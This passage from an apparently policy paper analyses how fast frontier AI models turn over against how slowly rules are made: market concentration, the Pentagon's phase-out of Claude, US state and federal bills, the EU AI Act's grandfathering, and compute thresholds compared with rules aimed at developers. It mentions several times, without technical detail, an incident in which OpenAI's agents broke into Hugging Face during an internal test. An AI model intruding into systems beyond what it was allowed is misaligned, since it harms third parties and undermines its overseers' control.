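The paper then compares a small developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Cheaper chips and better methods help both, increasing the small developer's effective computing power about fourfold a year. The leader's grows about fourteenfold because its spending also rises. The leader pulls away at first, but the gap closes as both approach the 1.7 floor and have less left to gain. By the paper's formula, the gap is widest a little more than three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. Using an older estimate of how performance improves with computing power, the gap is widest after about ten years.

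The result depends on models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The leader's advantage also lasts longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row, such as those AI agents often do.

Their data support part of the argument. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (fragments of text) have come much closer to the best models on a standard test of knowledge. But someone still had to train those cheap models, so this shows that users are catching up and is weaker evidence that new developers can. When Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in training, using model size as a rough proxy for computing power, the data were inconclusive, though the gap seemed to be constant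 or growing.

### A small group with changing leaders

The evidence points to a small group of leading companies that stays much the same while the leader changes. Leads last only weeks, and no company's chips or staff have kept it ahead of the others. But since 2023 the same three companies have traded the lead, or four if xAI's Grok 4 counts. xAI shows that a new company can join the group with enormous amounts of money, but may not stay there.

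Leading developers may not oppose every rule. Azoulay and colleagues count safety procedures among the assets that protect established firms, because a newcomer would have to build them from nothing. They warn that strict safety requirements could strengthen the leaders, much as the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, increased concentration among web service providers. The leaders may therefore resist limits on training the next model while supporting duties they already fulfil and smaller competitors cannot afford. *Up the Stack* argues that AI laboratories are more likely to make lasting profits from services that customers find hard to leave than from the models themselves, which would give the leaders another reason to look beyond any single model.

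A government that wants to regulate the next leading model can therefore guess fairly well who will build it, and can find most of the chips in a few owners' data centres. It has less time to deal with other developers. If a dangerous capability appears first in a closed model and the recent gap between closed and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model could have the same capability about four months later, and nobody could withdraw that model after its release.

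## Users, sales channels and political influence

A developer does not have to find customers for each new model, because people already use its app, its API or its partners' products. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when OpenAI put GPT-5 into the app, to about 1.2 billion in September 2026, even though OpenAI changed the model behind it several times in between.

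### How a new model reaches its users

App users get a new model without doing anything. The same is true when a model is the default in another product. Google builds its Gemini models into its search engine and Android phones, and Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into Copilot, the assistant in Word and Excel. Someone who searches the web or opens a document gets whichever model the company has chosen, and may not notice when it changes.

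Cloud marketplaces such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock sell businesses a choice of models from many developers. A firm with an account there has usually already settled the contract, the billing and much of the security review, so trying a new model may require changing only one line of its software.

OpenAI used most of these routes for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a release that OpenAI staged for safety reasons, starting with a limited set of organisations. The release was still meant to reach millions of people within days, through paid ChatGPT plans, the API, Azure and Bedrock.

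When ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users kept their accounts, subscriptions, saved preferences and chat history, but the tone of the answers and the limits on use changed. GPT-4o had been the default, with other models available from a menu. OpenAI replaced most of that menu with GPT-5, a set of models with a router that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. If a user reopened an old conversation, GPT-5 answered the next message. Free users who reached their limit now dropped to a smaller version of GPT-5.

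For most people, the model was the only part of ChatGPT that changed, which is why those attached to GPT-4o felt its loss so sharply. Condition (b), that few people depend on the new model yet, therefore held only until OpenAI had rolled out GPT-5. A student who used ChatGPT for homework on the Wednesday depended on GPT-5 by the weekend without having chosen it.

The same channel lets a developer withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A government that can give orders to the developer therefore has more control over a hosted model than it ever had over cars. But it cannot easily disperse the model's users, who will be waiting for the next model.

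### How often firms change supplier

Businesses choose their models more deliberately than people using an app, but most stay with the same supplier. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed companies for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11 percent had changed supplier, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 percent had changed nothing. Menlo also found that 45 percent of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 within a month of its release.

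Menlo's survey is more than a year old, and Menlo benefits if Anthropic's customers look loyal. OpenRouter's usage study supports the same conclusion but has a similar conflict of interest. Staying with a supplier is also weak evidence of lock-in, since a firm may stay because it likes the product.

Many firms have not yet chosen an AI supplier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Businesses are therefore far from fully locked in to their suppliers, and a rule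 that made switching easier would cost least if it came before the roughly four-fifths of firms not yet using AI have built anything with it.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department provides a better test than a survey, because in 2026 it ordered an end to its own use of Anthropic's models, which many of its staff wanted to keep. It had used them since 2024, and Claude was the first model approved for classified military networks. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes".

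On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk the same day. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo that gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's technology and set the same deadline for contractors' work for the department. Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

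| Target date | Where it came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | Six months from the announcement | Missed |
| 2 September 2026 | 180 days from the memo | Missed |
| 30 September 2026 | A government lawyer's forecast in August | Missed, or only just met |

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said the move was about 90 percent complete. On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI.

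Part of the delay came from software built around Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained prompts and workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool. According to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir had to switch models and rebuild parts of the product. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition. The military was then using Claude in its war with Iran.

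Staff were another obstacle. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), officials and contractors described colleagues who were stalling or preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The head of RunSafe Security, a contractor, thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department needed about half that, having fast-tracked the work and signed a deal with OpenAI almost as soon as its talks with Anthropic collapsed.

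Smaller organisations moved faster. Capital Brief reported that, within days of the ban, an investor in defence start-ups said companies in his portfolio were already replacing Claude. These companies had large defence contracts to protect and probably fewer certified systems to rebuild.

It is not certain when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael claimed in September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) reports that several people familiar with the matter told the BBC the department was still using Claude in the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief later told CBS the switch had not hindered operations. Palantir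 is the contractor responsible for the system, and no independent source has confirmed his claim.

One of the BBC's sources also said that Pentagon employees kept using Claude throughout the dispute, including the Mythos models. Anthropic did not have Claude Mythos Preview until April, after the ban. If the source is right, employees started using Anthropic's next generation of models while under orders to stop using the company as a supplier. This would be stronger evidence than a survey that customers stay with a supplier from one generation of models to the next, but it rests on a single anonymous account.

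Accounts differ on whether the replacements are as good. In March an IT contractor said Claude was the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. By September Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. Michael had a strong incentive to say so, but he and the contractor could both be right, since the rival models had improved in the meantime. In this respect, rapid turnover makes it easier to leave a supplier, because another company's next model will probably match the one it replaces.

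A new model does less to change how people reach it. Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's own platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his inbox.

### The courts and the supplier's power to update

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting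 Over AI Safety* noted that her judgment did not oblige the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The phase-out continued.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude once it was installed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

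That reasoning would apply to almost any developer, since almost all of them train and update their models. In its 13 October request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

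The ban eventually worked because it named the company, Anthropic, which released Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 while the Pentagon was removing Claude. The ban covered both models from their first day. A ban on one version of Claude would have been out of date before the Pentagon finished. At the pace Epoch AI recorded up to June 2026, about four models would take the lead in those seven months.

Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, a lesson Collingridge would have recognised. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money every year and looks wasteful until the first has to be replaced. Seven months is at best a rough guide to how long any other customer would need to switch, because few other governments could have had rival developers competing to replace Claude within days, and few have so many classified systems to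 recertify.

### Who can block a rule

Condition (c), that those who must comply cannot block the rule, depends on whether opposition also carries over. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that it does. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 opened a window for AI policy, and people worried about frontier models rushed to use it. In his view, they got few binding rules and left behind an organised, well-funded opposition. SB 1047's critics largely kept opposing the bill even after its supporters made concessions, and he expected them to be more effective next time because they already knew each other and which arguments worked.

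Campaign money has made that opposition more permanent. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules and can spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. But not all AI companies fund the same side. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

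The industry's largest defeat came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote preserved the states' existing powers but created no new rule. The moratorium's opponents only had to block a measure, which is usually easier in Congress than passing one, as supporters of a federal AI law will have to do.

The federal attempt to override state AI laws has continued through executive and agency action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal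 Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can displace a law such as Colorado's AI Act. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

A legal threat can influence lawmakers before any court has tested it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided. EPIC thinks the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

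The reason the trade group would rather lobby once in Washington than state by state is clear from its figures. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist, using his own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI.

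The main AI governance bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Their earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

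Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah with his own AI bill, objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At Epoch's pace, more than 20 models would take the lead in that time. States would be legally unable to add duties in the areas the freeze covers, even when a model was new and nobody yet depended on it. The trade group replies that conflicting state rules are hardest on small companies. This is a fair objection to a patchwork of state rules, but it does not explain why the national rule should also be weak.

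### Calls for a slower pace, and the accord

Some companies that a rule would bind asked for more restraint in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

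Employees pressed harder than their employers. In September, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, people who had recently left AI companies testified before the New York City Council. Giving up shares shows more conviction than signing an essay, though a few departures are little evidence of what most employees think.

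These appeals weaken the claim that developers will resist every rule, but they do not show that developers would accept a rule that bound them alone. Amodei's second and third steps depend on rivals and governments acting too.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is milder than what Amodei had asked for. It is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and does not limit the pace of development. Trump called it morally binding, and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

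The accord required little that its signatories had not already offered, so they had no need to block it. It may still matter if the auditors publish their findings. It also covers the six companies' future models, so it does not become outdated when a model is replaced. But a company can leave whenever the accord becomes inconvenient, most likely when a valuable model fails an audit.

### Models, incidents and elections

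If new models regularly opened the way for new rules, politicians would act soon after important releases, and sometimes they have. ChatGPT is the best-known case, although its model was only a modest improvement on what developers could already use through OpenAI's API. The app made the difference by making the model available to the public. The order against Fable 5 also followed a release within days, but it produced no lasting rule. Most models that took the lead on Epoch's index between 2024 and 2026 drew no comparable response.

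Incidents have a better record of prompting political action. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a Senate investigation, OpenAI's call for national rules, Amodei's essay and the accord all came within about eleven weeks. The break-in may not have caused all of them, since Astra was also rated a Critical model in that period. Members of Congress seem to expect more such events. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new cross-party House caucus plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction.

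The clearest change in who could block a rule came when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November, sixteen days after the vote, Trahan proposed to turn the FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws into a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The companies and their models were the same as in July, but Trahan would soon belong to the majority and might not need a Republican partner.

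In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may not care how a developer tests its next model. Politicians will probably want to be seen doing something about AI, but the poll is poor evidence of what voters want them to do.

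The election also left the Democrats without the votes to pass most laws alone. They will have 56 Senate seats but need 60 votes to end a filibuster, and their House majority is well below the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI, which would take subjects away from their committees. The states may act first, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments.

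The leading AI model changes every few weeks, so a legislator who wants to regulate the next model can nearly always find one that nobody uses yet. The votes to pass such a rule take much longer to gather, because congressional elections come only every two years.

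## Rules for new models, and rules for the companies that make them

Lawmakers with enough votes to pass a rule must still decide what it applies to. Most AI laws choose which models to cover by release date and by the computing power used to train them. A few also choose which companies to cover by revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate mainly the company. Whether a rule targets models or companies matters more for AI than the same choice does for most products, because AI developers replace their models often.

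### Old and new models in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A supplier has to document its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Suppliers of the most capable models also have to test them for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

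A model's release date determines when these duties begin. Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025) reports that they began on 2 August 2025 for models released from that day. The EU AI Act's *Article 111* gives suppliers of earlier models until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

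In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several other duties. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) rewrites the paragraph of Article 111 on high-risk systems and adds one on AI-generated content. It does not change the paragraph on general-purpose models, so the 2027 deadline still applies.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, so it has until that deadline to comply, but it plans to stop serving the model more than six months earlier, in January 2027. If it does, and no other service keeps selling the model in Europe, OpenAI will have sold GPT-4.1 for 21 months without ever having to publish a summary of its training data. A novelist who suspects that OpenAI trained the model on her books cannot use the Act to find out. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so it got no such delay.

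Like GPT-4.1, the models GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came out before the cut-off, and their developers have withdrawn them or plan to do so before August 2027. The two-year delay therefore in effect fully exempts most of the hosted models that Europeans were using when the duties began. When the delay ends, the duties will apply to the few that remain available, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro if Google keeps serving it, and to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

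Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the delay sensible, given how much work compliance takes. People who think the window reopens would recommend something similar. The EU left existing models alone, put its duties on the next ones, and let the old ones disappear as they were retired, whereas a similar exemption for cars would have lasted as long as people kept driving them.

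The Act is more generous to products that use AI, as the table shows.

| What is exempt | On the market before | Has to comply by |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark their output) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
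| High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same dates as other high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 |

The amendment postponed the cut-off for the recruitment software from 2 August 2026, so a company that launches such software in the autumn of 2027 will now be exempt. A single sale is enough to qualify. According to the amendment's preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same.

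The Act does not specify whether putting a new AI model inside recruitment software counts as a significant change. If it does, most of these exemptions will end within a year or two, when developers retire the underlying models. If it doesn't, the exemption could outlast many generations of models, and the company selling the software would have an interest in calling every change minor. The Act is strictest about old models, which disappear anyway, and most lenient about the products that employers and hospitals build their work around.

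### When a changed model counts as new

A law that treats old and new models differently needs a test for telling them apart. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the starting point in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is that a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language.

Under the guidelines, a model that its original developer keeps training is still the same model, whether the extra training happens before or after release. Another company that retrains the model becomes the supplier of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model that took 10^25 operations to train, that means more than about 3.3 × 10^24, which few customers could afford.

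This saves developers from redoing the paperwork each time they update the weights, and it keeps the duties attached to a model as it changes. But it fits badly with how developers now make their best models. Suppose a developer released a language model in spring 2025 and trained it further during 2026 into a much more capable reasoning model. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, these are the same model, and its supplier could claim the 2027 deadline. Outsiders could not easily dispute the claim, because they usually can't tell which models share a first round of training.

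Simmons & Simmons sets out two simple cases. If the original and the modified version both came out before August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply. If both came out later, both have to comply at once. A company that heavily retrains another developer's old model after the cut-off fits neither case. By the logic of the one-third test, it has made a new model and gets no delay, although the original developer could do the same work and perhaps keep its delay.

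Under the guidelines, whether a model counts as new depends on who trained it and how much computing power they used, regardless of what the model can do. The legal idea of a new model is therefore very different from that of a new generation. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

### The lag between laws and models

One way to compare the speed of lawmaking with the speed of AI progress is to divide the time from a law's proposal to its application by the typical interval between record-setting models. On Epoch AI's index, that interval has been about seven weeks since early 2024.

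| Law | Proposed | Applied | Months | Record-setting models at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | About 32 |
| California's SB 53, on frontier developers | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | About 7 |

The figure for the AI Act overstates what happened, because the pace was slower in the Act's early years. Legislators also added the chapter on general-purpose models only after the Commission's 2021 proposal. The figure for SB 53 has a similar problem, since its main duties entered the bill only in July 2025. Seven records may also represent only two or three real generations.

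The ratio is a useful warning about triggers. If legislators base a numerical threshold on the best model they know of, several better ones will probably be on sale by the time it applies. But the ratio does not show that a law is out of date when it takes effect. SB 53 names no model, and if its trigger works, it covers models released after the seven that appear in the meantime.

The Omnibus took much less time. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) reached the Council on 20 November 2025, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the finished law on 24 July 2026, to take effect three days later. The process took just over eight months, enough time for about five record-setting models. But the EU was under pressure to finish before the old deadline of 2 August, and the law mainly gave companies more time, so its speed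 is weak evidence that the EU could impose a new duty as quickly.

### How thresholds missed the next generation

A training compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models above 10^26. SB 1047 used the same number and, in its final form, applied only if training had also cost more than $100 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models were above the EU threshold at the end of 2024 and no known model was above the American one.

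Governments chose computing power for practical reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released, when it may already have been stolen. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and only once or twice a year, so the rule burdens hardly anyone. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that developers can estimate the computing power before they start, so they know in advance whether the rule will apply. Whoever runs the data centre may also be able to check.

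All this depended on models reliably improving with more computing power in the first stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that when legislators first proposed thresholds, people assumed this stage used roughly 99 percent of the total computing power.

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024, 17 days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly place the release shortly after the veto. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the models to reason at length before answering. Industry observers later estimated that this reinforcement learning took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute. The models also did better when they had more time to think, but a training threshold does not count the computing power they use to answer questions.

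SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the threshold from 1 January 2027, more than two years after o1-preview's release. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether the cost and amount of computation were the right basis for regulation at all. He had other reasons too, so o1 may have had little to do with the veto.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less computing power to train, because OpenAI got more improvement from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. If Epoch's speculative estimates are right, a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but missed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the better model.

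A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time. As computing power gets cheaper and developers' budgets grow, it eventually applies to models far behind the frontier and to smaller companies that may struggle to comply. SB 1047 included the $100 million test to prevent this. The same threshold can miss the best small model this year and cover an ordinary model three years later.

Even counting the computing power used to train a model is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power that another model uses to write training data, or that a failed run uses before engineers restart it. They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a much more efficient design. The developer could use that design to train a second model with far less computing power, and the second model might escape the law even though the first made it possible.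 Each state could answer these questions differently, and a developer could try to keep a model just below the threshold.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these problems and propose a smaller role for thresholds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that mistakes matter little when the duty is light, such as registering a model with the government. Bommasani and colleagues would use computing power only as a simple first filter, and would let regulators change both the measure and the number. The AI Act has some of this flexibility. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations on other grounds, including its test results or having at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models it has missed.

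*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggests that the extra grounds for applying the Act's stricter duties probably won't have much effect. The EU's AI Office has few staff and needs a clear cut-off, so in practice it will probably rely on the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The paper also suggests that regulators have been working from an unwritten list of the few leading developers, even though the Act regulates models. For example, whenever OpenAI makes a new model, the Commission can decide that the stricter duties apply to it.

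A threshold could also move by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. No one would have to update a number, and a small model as good as o1-mini would count. But no one can apply this definition until a model has been trained and tested, which is too late for a rule about training. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under a law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

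### The case for developer-based rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law should apply to companies that develop frontier AI and cover everything risky those companies do. In their example, the law would apply to a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 alone is many times that.

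They compare banks with drug makers. American regulators approve each drug separately, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Financial products change constantly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Much of the law therefore applies to the bank itself and becomes stricter as the bank grows. AI models look more like financial products, because a developer can change a model after selling it, and a change to a filter may matter as much as a change to the weights.

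A developer-based rule also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. The law could require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it finds in any model it is training, storing or selling. It would also have to disclose any big step it planned between reports, whether it called the step a release, an update or a new training method. Such a rule would cover the gradual changes that Facchini found under unchanged product names.

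Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its security. Two models could also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a skilled autonomous agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Testing either one alone might reveal little to worry about. A rule about company procedures could also have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

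The strongest objection to the idea that the window reopens was that companies persist from one generation to the next. That persistence helps a lawmaker who has given up on the idea. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably build the next leading models, a duty on those companies will already be in force when the models arrive. Lawmakers don't have to predict how the developers will train the models or pass another bill in time. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic worked this way.

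Such a rule meets condition (a) for every later model, because lawmakers settled it earlier. It doesn't need (b), since it applies however many people depend on the model. It doesn't help with (c), because the company that has to obey the rule also employs the lobbyists.

It may even make (c) harder to meet. The AI Act avoided a fight over GPT-4.1 by leaving it alone. A law that covers everything a company sells cannot offer this concession so easily, and it threatens revenue the company already has. Its supporters could phase the duties in, but that would be grandfathering again. A reporting duty might pass without much of a fight because it doesn't interrupt sales, but a duty to withdraw a dangerous model probably wouldn't.

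### Three state laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It identifies four things a threshold could measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of making a model, the model's abilities, and its effect on society (such as how many people use it). Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose the measure closest to their purpose. They caution against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company like DeepSeek can produce an influential model, while a large firm in another industry may only be trying AI out.

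SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, bases its requirements on training compute and company revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. If it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it has to publish a safety framework and follow it.

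New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The final version replaced this spending threshold with California's test of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

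Illinois's SB 315 is the third law in the group. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the three as a harmonised approach with common requirements. That description is more about what companies must do than which companies must do it. Two states with the same requirements could still cover different companies if they count computing power differently.

| Law | Test of the model | Test of the company | What sets off a duty |
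|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | None | Training a covered model |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Being a frontier developer, or releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| RAISE Act (final version) | Over 10^26 operations | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Being a large frontier developer |

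SB 53 comes close to a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested two months earlier, in which training one large model brings the whole company under the law. SB 53 fixes part of the problem with GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train and the law had applied in August 2025, OpenAI would have needed a safety framework whatever it released next. But if GPT-5 took fewer, even counting reinforcement learning, OpenAI would not have had to publish a release report on its best model.

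The revenue test also has a weakness, because a company with no product has no revenue, however much it spends on training. Such a company may be developing a more dangerous model than its rivals sell, yet it would have only the law's lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

### Newcomers below the line

DeepSeek is the hardest case for any threshold based on size. Epoch estimates that its V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computing power at which the state laws apply. DeepSeek might also fall below a $1 billion spending line. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a rule for the largest developers will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many such companies, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily on making hospitals, power grids and other essential services harder to attack.

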